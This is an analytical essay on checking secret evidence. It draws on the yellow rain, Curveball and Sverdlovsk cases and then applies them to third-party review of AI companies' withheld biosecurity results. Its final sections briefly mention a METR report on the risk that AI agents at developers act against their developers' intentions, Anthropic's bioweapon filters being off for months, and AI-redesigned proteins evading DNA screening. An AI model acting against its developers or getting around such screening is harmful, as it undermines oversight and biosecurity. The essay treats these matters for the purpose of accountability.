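On 13 September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had "physical evidence" of three potent toxins from Southeast Asia. The toxins were trichothecenes, which are produced by moulds that grow on grain. *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker 2001) gives both sides of the dispute that followed. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson 2008) is less neutral, since Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, led the scientific opposition to the US claim. But it relies heavily on declassified embassy telegrams, which the Meselson Archive's *Yellow Rain Telegrams Cited in Meselson-Robinson 2008* lists by number.

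The evidence came first from the Hmong, a highland people in Laos whom the CIA had recruited to fight the communists. After 1975, many fled to Thailand, where they described aircraft releasing coloured smoke or a yellow liquid that fell like rain, followed by vomiting, bleeding and death. The US embassy in Bangkok passed some of these accounts to Washington in 1978, cautioning that they were "raw information rather than confirmed fact".

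Later investigators were less careful. A US Army medical team that visited the camps in 1979 spoke only to refugees who said they had witnessed attacks, and its questionnaire included the question "Where were you when it happened?" Nearly all the accounts from Laos came from two camps run by former officers of the defeated Hmong army, according to Tucker, and many refugees saw cooperation with the Americans as a way to gain asylum. The anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin later examined the records of 217 interviews and found that only five people had described the full set of symptoms in the government's report.

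In July 1981, Sharon Watson, a toxicologist in military intelligence, suggested that trichothecenes would explain the symptoms. The government had Chester Mirocha at the University of Minnesota test a sample of leaves and stems from Cambodia, and he found three trichothecenes in it. Haig's physical evidence was almost certainly that one sample.

### Pollen in the poison

In January 1982, a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, put some yellow rain under a microscope and saw mainly pollen. Laboratories in several countries went on to examine at least 100 samples and found mainly pollen in all of them. US officials disclosed the pollen in November 1982, but they treated it as part of the weapon. Watson called the combination "a very clever, clever mixture" and said the pollen would hold the toxins in a victim's lungs.

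Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia. No two spots had the same mixture, even on a single leaf, which would be very odd for material from a Soviet factory. The grains were also hollow, as pollen is after a bee digests it. Thomas Seeley, a zoologist at Yale, heard a description of the spots and concluded that they were bee droppings. In March 1984, he and Meselson were in Thailand with a local bee specialist when wild honeybees, flying too high to be easily seen, covered an acre or more with hundreds of thousands of yellow spots.

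Villagers in eastern China had seen similar showers in 1976, and some also thought aircraft were spraying poison. Chinese scientists published the correct explanation in 1977, four years before Haig's speech, but Western investigators did not learn of it until 1983.

Bees explain the yellow spots, but about 30% of the refugees' accounts described something other than an oily yellow liquid. Defenders of the charge also asked why bees would choose rebel villages. Meselson and his colleagues replied that refugees reported attacks and handed over samples when American officials were there to collect them. The Chinese episode supports this reply, since bees there had caused the same alarm without a war. Meselson and Robinson attribute the deaths and injuries to disease, explosions, smoke and riot-control agents such as tear gas. That is plausible, but nobody can now examine most of the victims.

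### A toxin that other laboratories could not find

The laboratory results were therefore crucial, and nearly all came from Minnesota. Joseph Rosen, a food scientist at Rutgers University, independently reported trichothecenes in a sample that ABC News had obtained. He and Mirocha also both found them in tissue from a Cambodian man whom the government described as an attack victim. But the toxins were most concentrated in the man's stomach and intestines, so he could have eaten them in mouldy food.

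Government laboratories, by contrast, found no trichothecenes. The US Army tested 251 environmental samples, and Porton Down tested about 50, along with 20 samples of blood or other biological material. Swedish and French defence laboratories also found none. The Army and Porton Down found none even in portions of the sample in which Minnesota had reported its highest level, 143 parts per million of a trichothecene called T-2, though they should have been able to detect a few parts per million.

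Supporters of the charge said the toxins had broken down in storage, and a US Navy researcher found that trichothecenes disappear from the surface of a leaf in less than a week. But the sample with 143 parts per million reached the Minnesota laboratory seven months after the alleged attack. If the toxin decays quickly in such material, that laboratory should not have found so much of it, and if it is stable, the other laboratories should have found it too.

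The comparison with unexposed people was also much weaker than the government had claimed. Its public reports said that trichothecenes appeared only in samples from alleged attacks and never in controls. In 1983, the Minnesota laboratory published results for about 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims, of which nearly 40% were positive. But an internal report from the Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center in 1987 listed positive results for 24 of 146 controls, or about 16%. Dividing one rate by the other gives

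40% / 16.4% ≈ 2.4.

The comparison is rough because one figure counts samples and the other counts people. On these numbers, a positive result was about two and a half times as likely for an alleged victim as for a control, but the public reports had made such a result look close to proof of an attack. Diet or contamination could easily account for the difference. The Minnesota laboratory had worked with large quantities of the same toxins for years, so traces might have contaminated the samples. The internal report concluded that the blood and urine could not serve as evidence of an attack.

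### The investigation that Washington kept quiet

From 1983 to 1986, a joint team from the State and Defense Departments reinterviewed refugees and compared their accounts with those of others who had been in the same place, checks that should have come before the accusation. One man who had reportedly seen attacks "with his own eyes" now said that he had only heard about them. A resistance leader had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly occurred, but had never seen evidence of one. The team also investigated 36 suspected attacks over seven months and found no medical confirmation of any.

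In November 1985, the team told Washington that the information about Laos was "too incomplete or implausible" to support conclusions. Meselson and Robinson call this a negative finding, which is slightly too strong, since the team did not say that no attack had happened. The government never publicly acknowledged the finding, and outsiders learned of it only through the Freedom of Information Act.

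The government's main report, published in March 1982, cited a defector from the Laotian air force who had "surmised" that the smoke from his rockets was poisonous. A US Air Force pilot had already questioned the man again and thought it very unlikely that the rockets held toxic agents. The Bangkok embassy had sent that opinion to Washington in January 1981, but the government ignored this check too.

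Endorsements by allies made the American case look better supported than it was. In December 1982, the British minister Douglas Hurd said his government fully supported the American position, and in 1983 the French foreign minister claimed "firm and convincing evidence". But neither country's defence laboratory found the toxin. The two governments may have had other intelligence, but a legislator who treated their statements as independent confirmation would have given the Minnesota results far too much weight.

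When the public evidence did not hold up, US officials said they had "compelling" evidence that was too sensitive to release. The 1986 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute said it would be wrong to pay any attention to such statements. That goes a little too far, because secret evidence can be good. But the officials had already misjudged the evidence that outsiders could examine, which was a strong reason to doubt their judgement of the rest.

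Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, argued that waiting for scientific proof would have endangered thousands of people, and that the evidence at least justified expressing concern publicly. This is a reasonable defence of speaking early. It would have justified saying, as the Bangkok embassy did in 1978, that the reports were alarming and unconfirmed, but Haig claimed much more.

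The United States has never formally withdrawn the charge. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) noted that the administration was still repeating it that year. In 1991, Robert Gates, then the nominee for CIA director, admitted that the related accusation about Afghanistan had been false. A decade later, Tucker found no retraction for Southeast Asia, and several of the original analysts still stood by their conclusions. In a book chapter, Meselson and Robinson conclude that nobody used chemical or biological weapons there apart from riot-control agents. The next chapter, *“Yellow Rain” Biological Warfare Agent Use*, is subtitled "Evidence and Remaining Questions".

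Some questions remain. Laos and Vietnam refused to let UN investigators visit the alleged attack sites, and in 1982 the investigators reported that they could neither prove the allegations nor disregard them. Suspicion of the Soviet Union was reasonable, as the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk eventually confirmed. Tucker thinks that Vietnamese and Laotian forces may have used some unidentified chemical. Even if he is right, almost no sound evidence still supports Haig's claim about toxins.

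### Curveball's route to the Security Council

On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell described Iraqi "biological weapons factories on wheels and on rails" to the UN Security Council. He called them "one of the most worrisome things" in the intelligence file, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector’s Unreliability*. Powell's main source was Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany whom US intelligence knew as Curveball. The Iraq Survey Group (2004) recounted that Curveball said Iraq had built seven mobile production units and that three had begun to produce biological agents. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *CURVEBALL Background* (2005) records that he claimed to be a project manager with intimate knowledge of the programme.

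Germany's foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed summaries to a branch of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. Between January 2000 and September 2001, that branch sent nearly 100 reports to other US agencies without trying to find out whether he was honest. In 2005, a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, chaired by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, found that the branch had considered itself only a "conduit" and had left the checking to analysts. The analysts could judge whether his story was technically plausible, but they could not question him, and someone with an engineering degree could invent a plausible story about machinery.

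The wording became firmer as the story moved through the government:

- In December 2000, an intelligence report said that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, and that the agencies could not confirm it.
- In October 2001, CIA analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents.
- In September 2002, George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile production units.
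- In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate, which is supposed to be the agencies' most authoritative judgement, said with "high confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons.

By then, three more people had each supplied one report about mobile facilities. Those reports do not come close to justifying the change from "suggests" to "we know".

### One man counted several times

The October estimate attributed its judgement about mobile facilities to multiple sources. The commission's account of those sources shows how little the phrase meant.

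| Source | Reports on mobile facilities | What became of them |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | The CIA recalled them as fabricated in May 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | 1 | He took his claim back in October 2003 |
| A man associated with the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | The Pentagon had labelled him a fabricator in May 2002, but failed to recall his report |
| A fourth source | 1 | It also proved problematic, but the details are classified |

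Curveball supplied about 97% of the reports. The estimate also used a report from a man the Pentagon had discredited five months earlier.

Counting one source several times can change a conclusion completely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the mobile laboratories exist, which means odds of 0.25, and that a source is three times as likely to describe them if they exist as if they don't. Four independent sources would raise the odds to

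0.25 × 3⁴ ≈ 20,

or a probability of about 95%. If all four reports come from one man, they should count only once:

0.25 × 3 = 0.75,

or about 43%. He could file another 96 reports without changing the answer much, because they would all be false if he was lying. Readers of the AI literature could make the same mistake when several policy papers cited one MIT classroom exercise.

The three other people were not simply repeating Curveball. Investigators found no link between him and the Iraqi National Congress, according to The New York Sun's *Libya May Be Hiding Germs, Chemicals, Report Warns*. But the single report from each of them made his hundred reports look corroborated. The support from foreign governments was less independent, because a second foreign intelligence service that backed his reporting, despite its own doubts, also got its information from him.

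In the spring of 2003, after the invasion, coalition forces captured two trailers in Iraq. Curveball was shown photographs and said that some components resembled those he had described. In May, the CIA cited the trailers as evidence that Iraq had been hiding a biological weapons programme. The trailers seemed to confirm Curveball's story, but the CIA thought they were laboratories partly because he had said so. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, found that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

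Another supposed confirmation may never have happened. A CIA message from December 2002 claimed that US contractors had confirmed or replicated the mobile laboratory design, and added "it works". *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg investigated and concluded that nobody had built a replica. Apparently there were only the drawings that Powell showed to the Security Council. Even a working replica would not have proved that Iraq had such a laboratory, since it would have shown only that one was possible.

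### The doubts, and where they stopped

Only one American met Curveball before the war. A Defense Department official working with the CIA saw him in May 2000, during an inconclusive attempt to find out whether he had been exposed to a biological agent. Curveball had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. The official mentioned his concerns informally to the CIA.

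Two foreign intelligence services gave another warning in 2001, when they noted that satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball's trailers supposedly took. Analysts discounted this and speculated that the wall was a temporary structure meant to deceive them. In April 2002, a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that it thought much of Curveball's information was true, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

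That autumn, a German representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be making things up, but said his service would publicly deny the warning to avoid embarrassment. The division chief says he passed the warning on. He did not think it was very important, because he assumed there were other sources. This understandable mistake is a danger in any secret case that several offices share, because each can see that its own evidence is weak and still believe that another office has strong evidence.

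The most important argument over Curveball took place at a CIA meeting on 19 December 2002. An operations officer said that nobody had properly vetted him and that the agency should not rely on him. An analyst answered that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and corroborated by another source, and the analyst appears to have won. The next day, the Germans allowed the US government to use his information publicly but again refused to let the Americans question him. They also refused to certify the information or release the original transcripts, according to the National Security Archive.

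On the eve of Powell's speech, the official who had met Curveball emailed his concerns. *The Dots Never Existed*, a repost of a press article about a Senate inquiry, quotes a CIA official's reply: "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". Nobody told Powell about the doubts, and he did not know that the Pentagon had declared another of his sources a fabricator. CIA officials later gave conflicting accounts of who had warned whom, so the commission could not establish exactly why the doubts did not reach him.

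The Germans' account also needs caution. In the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, five senior German officials said they had warned the Americans that Curveball never claimed to have produced germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so. That is hard to reconcile with the meeting in 2000, which US officials had arranged partly to test his claim that he had been present at an accident with a biological agent that killed several colleagues. By 2005, each government also had an obvious reason to blame the other.

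Analysts had good grounds for suspicion, because Iraq had hidden a real biological weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War and US intelligence had underestimated it. But that experience led them to treat failed searches as a sign of concealment, which made their belief almost impossible to disprove. One CIA memorandum said that years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors indicated that the mobile units were "well hidden". Each failure should instead have made the analysts slightly less confident that the units existed, because a search might fail 90% of the time if they were very well hidden but would fail every time if there were none.

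An outside check exposed forged evidence in another part of the case against Iraq. US agencies had held since October 2002 documents about a supposed deal to buy uranium from Niger, but the CIA had not established whether they were genuine. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received copies, it immediately recognised them as forgeries. One referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday. Careful reading of the documents was enough to detect the forgery, but no outsider got a comparable look at Curveball's transcripts before the war.

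### Two days in Baghdad

The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had possessed or been developing mobile production units. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared biological weapons shortly after the Gulf War, and found no direct evidence of plans for a new programme after 1996. It thought Iraq had kept some trained scientists and equipment that it could have used again, so the pre-war fear of a revived programme had some basis, but the claim that one already existed was wrong.

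Official inquiries blamed the intelligence agencies more than the informant. The Silberman-Robb commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons, as the Arms Control Association reported. The commission mainly blamed the error about biological weapons on their reliance on Curveball, and criticised them for not telling policymakers how much depended on him. A Senate committee had already found that the October estimate's main judgements were overstated or unsupported by the intelligence, according to *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004).

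Curveball had said that he worked at an Iraqi engineering centre until 1999 and that one mobile unit had started production as early as 1997. A CIA officer who went to Baghdad in September 2003 told SpyTalk that the story collapsed when the officer's team had been in the city for two days. Curveball's former boss said that Curveball had walked out at the end of 1994, complaining of low pay and boring work. The US government could hardly have sent the same team before the war, but it could have told the Security Council that no American had been allowed to question Curveball. He admitted in 2011 that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

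## Secret evidence that proved right about the Soviet weapons programme

Matthew Meselson was right about yellow rain, but for most of the 1980s he also doubted a second American accusation against the Soviet Union that turned out to be true. In April and May 1979, more than 60 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock, and people can catch it by handling infected animals, eating their meat or inhaling the bacterium's spores. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. US intelligence agencies blamed a military laboratory in the city, but kept most of their evidence secret. If the agencies were right, the Soviet Union was probably breaking the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which it had signed.

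### What the agencies had in 1980

*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces the accusation through declassified documents. In October 1979, the CIA heard rumours of an accident from a Soviet emigrant but thought the evidence was insufficient. Analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from that spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in Sverdlovsk, and learned that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city.

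By March 1980 the agencies were much more confident. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* attributed the outbreak to an accident at the military facility and reported a "high probability" that the Soviets still had an active weapons programme there. The State Department agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks, but found inadequate evidence of current production.

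Some of the evidence was flawed, even though the conclusion was right. A CIA memorandum described the Soviets' almost exclusive use of military forces to deal with the outbreak as suspicious, but later investigators found that the military had played little or no part in the public health work. Civilian officials had set up highway checkpoints to confiscate uninspected meat, and fire brigades had washed buildings and trees, so much of the activity fitted either explanation. Early reports estimated a thousand deaths, about fifteen times the number that investigators later confirmed.

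### Why the meat story seemed plausible

Early in 1980, a CIA analyst named Julian Hoptman invited Meselson to the agency's headquarters to help assess the outbreak, and hosted him at his own house. According to the Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Correspondence*, Meselson believes he saw everything that Hoptman saw, including reports from human sources. But in a letter the following year, Meselson (1981) wrote that he had been briefed only up to the "secret" level, and that the accident explanation had not convinced him. Either way, he had seen far more than the public, but he lacked access to Sverdlovsk, which was closed to foreigners.

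Meselson recalled in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* that his main difficulty was the timing. Textbooks said that people fell ill five to seven days after exposure to anthrax, but new cases had appeared in Sverdlovsk for six weeks. That seemed to fit bad meat, which can sit in a refrigerator, better than a cloud of spores, which soon blows away. The American analysts had noticed the same problem and supposed that inhaled spores killed the first victims and contaminated meat killed the later ones. Meselson doubted their sources because the intelligence reports contained no evidence of intestinal anthrax. An American physicist who lived in Sverdlovsk during part of the outbreak told journalists that he had not heard of it until he returned home.

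In April 1988, after years of requests from Meselson, Soviet physicians presented their account in three American cities. They described 96 cases and 64 deaths, and traced them to a single batch of badly sterilised bone meal that farmers had fed to their animals. They showed autopsy photographs of damaged intestines. They attributed a cluster of cases at a ceramics factory to infected meat that had gone on sale there on 8 April.

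In *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1988), Meselson called this account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks. He later told Statecraft that he had only been reporting what the Soviets said, and should have made clear that he did not necessarily believe it. This is only a partial defence, because he called for more research in the article but also wrote that further Soviet documents might remove "any remaining reasonable doubt" that the outbreak was natural. In 1989, according to Wampler and Blanton, he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. It would have been accurate to say that nobody outside the Soviet Union had been able to check it.

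Meselson had also misread a clue. In 1980 he looked up the villages where a Soviet veterinary journal had reported livestock deaths, and found that four of them lay in a straight line. He guessed that they were on a highway.

The people who reassured Meselson may not have known the truth either. He suspects the lie began with the officers at Compound 19. Soviet diplomats could not find out where the laboratory was, so they were in no position to vouch for what had happened inside it. Meselson recalls one of them asking him for its longitude and latitude, which the foreign ministry had to declare under the treaty but could not get from the defence ministry.

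### An admission without details

Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992, as president of Russia, he told President George H. W. Bush that the Americans had been right. In May he said publicly that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause." The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79* (1992) reported that US intelligence analysts saw his statement as a final vindication.

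Yeltsin's admission was good evidence, since governments rarely confess to treaty violations they have not committed. But he was repeating what the KGB had told him, and he gave no details that anyone could check. Later that year, the chairman of a disarmament committee Yeltsin had created doubted that the infection had come from the military facility.

Two Russian pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept notes from 42 autopsies. In 1993 they and their colleagues published evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores. According to The Independent, the official Soviet inquiry had reported damage to the intestines but not the lungs. The autopsies were strong evidence against the meat explanation, but they could not show where the spores came from.

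### A map, five reservists and one day's wind

*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) located the source of the outbreak. The investigators visited the city in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they reconstructed the cases from gravestones, hospital lists, the pathologists' notes and a government list of 68 dead people whose families were due compensation. Guillemin directed interviews with relatives and survivors to find out where each patient had been before falling ill. The team compiled a table of 66 people who had died and 11 who had survived.

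The investigators then combined four kinds of evidence:

1. **The date.** Five of the patients lived and worked in other parts of the city, but had attended military reserve classes at Compound 32, an army base next to the laboratory. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the men went home every evening. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April. If everyone had caught the disease from the same cloud, it must have passed in the daytime within those three days.
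2. **The patients' locations.** The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, and plotted where each had probably spent the daytime that week. Fifty-seven were in a strip about 4 kilometres long that ran from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived inside the strip but worked elsewhere.
3. **The animals.** Livestock had died in six villages south of the city, and all six lay on the same line, the farthest 50 kilometres from the laboratory. Four of them were presumably the ones Meselson had found on a map in 1980.
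4. **The wind.** Airport records gave the wind direction every three hours. Between the reservists' arrival and the first illness, the wind blew along the line on only one day, 2 April, when it did so from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m.

The wind could have matched by luck. For the rest of April, winds from that direction made up fewer than 2% of the airport's reports. If each of the three possible days had a 2% chance of such a wind, the chance that at least one of them would match is

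1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.06,

or about one in 17. That would be a modest coincidence by itself. It is much harder to believe that bad meat would also have picked out people along a narrow strip, including reservists who were there only during the day, and animals on the same line far outside the city.

The study also resolved Meselson's old objection about timing. Experiments on monkeys had shown that inhaled spores can survive in the lungs for weeks, so a single day's exposure could produce cases until the middle of May. Meselson had reasoned correctly from the textbook incubation period for people, but that figure came from very limited data and was wrong.

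None of the patients was younger than 24, and the investigators could only guess why. Some Russian officials continued to reject the findings. In 1998, Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev asked how people could have fallen ill 50 kilometres away when nobody on the base did. But the victims at that distance were sheep and a cow, and the government's list of the dead included five residents of Compound 19.

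The map could not show what the laboratory had been doing. A large release of anthrax would have pointed to weapons production, but the team's estimate was small enough to be compatible with defensive research, which the treaty permits. The Defense Intelligence Agency's 1986 estimate had been at least 10,000 times larger. William Patrick, a veteran of the former American weapons programme, said that he and other experts "hooted" at the team's figure.

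### Pasechnik's private testimony

The best evidence of a weapons programme came from people who had worked in it. In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet research institute, defected to Britain. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) recounts that Pasechnik's institute belonged to Biopreparat, a huge organisation that the Soviet Union had built since the mid-1970s to develop biological weapons under civilian cover. It employed several thousand scientists and technicians, according to *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* in The Irish Times.

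Britain shared Pasechnik's account with the United States, but neither government announced it. President Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta in December 1989 and did not raise the subject. On 14 May 1990, the British and American ambassadors in Moscow protested privately. The Spectator (1993) named Pasechnik more than three years after his defection and claimed to be the first in the British press to do so.

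Both governments probably kept quiet to protect Pasechnik and to learn what else he knew before the Soviets could hide it. They were also negotiating with Gorbachev over the future of Germany, and a public scandal might have further weakened his fading power at home. Nor did they need to persuade the public before asking for inspections. In 1980, by contrast, White House leaks publicised the Sverdlovsk accusation before the Soviet reply arrived, and some people thought this had ruined any chance of settling the matter through diplomacy.

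Private pressure worked slowly. In January 1990, before the protest, the Soviet foreign ministry had proposed exchanging some information about Sverdlovsk, but the defence minister objected that this would contradict earlier denials. In August, the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, took talking points that included the sentence "We have no biological weapons" to a meeting with his American counterpart. The two sides eventually negotiated the first British and American visits to Biopreparat sites, which took place in January 1991. The visitors left more suspicious, but the Soviet government continued its denials.

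### What Alibek got right, and what remains in dispute

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who had earlier run one of the largest Soviet production plants, defected in 1992. He described a programme far bigger than the one the United States had alleged in the 1980s. An American team supported the central part of his story when it inspected Stepnogorsk in 1995, after Kazakhstan became independent. The new plant that the Soviets had built there after the Sverdlovsk accident could have made hundreds of tons of anthrax in less than a year.

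This history also helps to explain how Andrew Weber interpreted Anthropic's report in 2026. He appears to be the Andy Weber who supplied Hoffman's photograph of the inside of the Stepnogorsk plant. If so, he has seen a real weapons factory behind a civilian cover story, which gives him good reason to suspect others but may also make him too quick to do so.

Alibek is less reliable on Sverdlovsk itself. According to The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)*, he dated the accident to Friday 30 March. The five reservists did not arrive until the following Monday, so his date is wrong unless all five caught anthrax some other way.

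Alibek also said that a technician had removed a clogged filter and left a note saying it needed replacing. In 1991, a retired general said instead that someone had started work in the early morning without turning on the safety filters. Meselson told Statecraft that he did not know whether the filter story was true. Alibek's claim that Compound 19 made anthrax on an industrial scale supports the intelligence agencies' view of a large release but conflicts with the scientists' estimate. Compound 19 belonged to the military, whereas Biopreparat was the programme's civilian arm, and even its managers were not cleared to know about the highest-level decisions. Alibek therefore deserves more trust about the Biopreparat institutes and plants he helped to run than about Compound 19.

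The American agencies had a similar record. They were right about the accident and the weapons programme, but they wrongly attributed the later deaths to meat and greatly overestimated the number of victims. The State Department's small dissent looks fairly accurate, because the Soviets had to stop producing anthrax at Sverdlovsk after the accident and moved the work elsewhere.

### The price of waiting, and the missing base rate

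Thirteen years passed between the outbreak and Yeltsin's admission, and more than fifteen before the map appeared in *Science*. PBS notes that the Soviet Union continued its weapons programme throughout the dispute. Anyone who had insisted on public proof before acting would have waited until the Soviet Union no longer existed. Independent review did not shorten the wait. Meselson had seen secret reports and heard the Soviet physicians, but he still needed the victims' addresses and permission to visit their homes.

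It is tempting to add up the famous cases. Yellow rain and Iraq's mobile laboratories count against secret evidence and the Soviet programme counts for it, which suggests that such claims are true about a third of the time. That number is worthless, because nobody drew the cases at random. Suppose governments make 100 accusations based on secret evidence and 80 are true. If historians write about half of the false ones, because they are scandals, and only one in twenty of the true ones, the known record will contain

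20 × 0.5 = 10 false claims and 80 × 0.05 = 4 true ones.

A reader of that record would think about 29% of secret claims are true, when the real figure is 80%. A different filter could make governments look much more reliable than they are, and claims that nobody resolves never enter the record.

Even the same accuser's track record can mislead. The Reagan administration pressed the charges about yellow rain and Sverdlovsk as a single case against the Soviet Union. Wampler and Blanton think the collapse of the yellow rain charge probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about Sverdlovsk. The inference was reasonable, but it led him to the wrong conclusion.

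## Ways to have withheld findings checked by third parties

In 1980 the CIA showed Meselson its secret reports on Sverdlovsk, but he could not tell whether the accusation was true because he could not visit the city. An outsider who reads an AI company's withheld results may be in a similar position. A useful check has to establish that the evidence exists, the method was sound, the conclusion follows from the evidence, and there is a good reason to withhold it.

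Secret claims have failed on each of these points. The replica of Iraq's mobile laboratory apparently never existed, the Army's yellow rain team interviewed only self-described witnesses, and Haig's accusation almost certainly rested on one sample. Needless secrecy is easier to overlook, because a reviewer who finds the evidence convincing may not ask why it is secret. For example, RAND withheld the names of two chatbots that it had found did not help an attacker.

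A review's credibility depends on who chose the reviewers, what they saw, whether they could disagree in public, and who paid them. Weber and Monarez, for instance, may have seen only the text that Anthropic was about to publish.

### Government testers

Governments are the obvious reviewers of evidence about weapons, since they already employ specialists with security clearances and can store documents securely. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models by agreement with developers, sometimes before release. In November 2024 the two bodies (the American one under a different name) published a joint report on their tests of a Claude model, including biological tests. Several developers also share many details of their own evaluations with such institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*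 (2025).

Taxpayers fund both institutes, so neither depends on developers' fees. But they need a developer's consent to run tests, and a company that disliked one set of results could refuse the next test.

The institutes also keep secrets, and a government may endorse a claim for political reasons, as Britain perhaps did with yellow rain. A legislator should therefore ask for the testers' own report rather than rely on a minister's summary.

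### What METR reviewed at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its review of the February 2026 report is a good example of how to check a partly redacted document. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark every place where their conclusions depended on evidence that readers could not see. METR published both the original and updated reviews and explained how they differed, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report as well.

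However, that review covered only the report's section on whether AI could automate research and development. The report also had two sections on chemical and biological weapons, and its table of contents listed an item only as "[Appendix redacted]".

The biological sections needed scrutiny too. In February, Anthropic listed real-time filters among its protections against known weapons. In August, it disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded its February verdict. Constantin (2026) reported the change in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Someone who read only the unredacted text in February might well have missed the problem, since finding it would probably have required records of which conversations the filters covered. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting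 the gap, but the public had relied on the earlier verdict for six months.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. It said that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing "important to our conclusions". Readers can't see the other redacted passages, but they know that someone who did see them thought they made no difference to the conclusions. A reviewer of a biological trial could also say whether anything important to the conclusions had been redacted.

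### STREAM, a standard for reporting the tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for how developers report chemical and biological tests of their models. It has 28 criteria, and a report can earn one point, half a point or nothing on each. Among other things, a developer has to state how many questions the test contained, how it graded the answers, which safeguards were on, and what result would have changed its conclusion. The developer also has to describe any notable disagreement over what the results meant.

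McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer leave out hazardous details without losing points if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and prints a statement from that party in its report. They also recommend publishing at least one sample question, with dangerous parts blacked out if necessary. Their made-up example hides the pathogen and the protocol but gives the question's difficulty as the 54th percentile. That number doesn't help an attacker, but it shows sceptics that the developer did not pick its hardest question.

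The STREAM standard would have exposed some of the problems that Ho and Berg found. A developer that wrote down both its scoring scale and the score it would treat as dangerous would almost certainly have noticed a threshold of 125%. But that threshold came from an uplift study, a trial with human participants, and the first version of STREAM is mainly for benchmarks, in which testers put questions to a model. It offers only preliminary guidance on uplift studies, which are more important evidence for policy than benchmarks are.

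STREAM also grades the reporting and not the test, so a developer could get full marks for a perfect description of a worthless test. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. Half of the eight authors worked at METR or SecureBio, so they know the subject well, but their organisations would also get work from outside reviews.

### Microsoft's data at IBBIS

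Microsoft has the most complete arrangement for having a withheld biological finding checked by third parties. Companies that make synthetic DNA use screening software to catch orders for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used open-source AI tools to redesign proteins of concern on computers, and found that the screening software could not reliably detect the new versions. They then developed patches that greatly improved detection.

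Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a project that the company began in late 2023 and worked on confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. This followed the cybersecurity practice of keeping a new flaw quiet until a fix is available. The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, after the fixes were in wide use. Microsoft had consulted government agencies and outside experts about what to publish. Some wanted full openness so that the work could be reproduced, while others wanted restraint.

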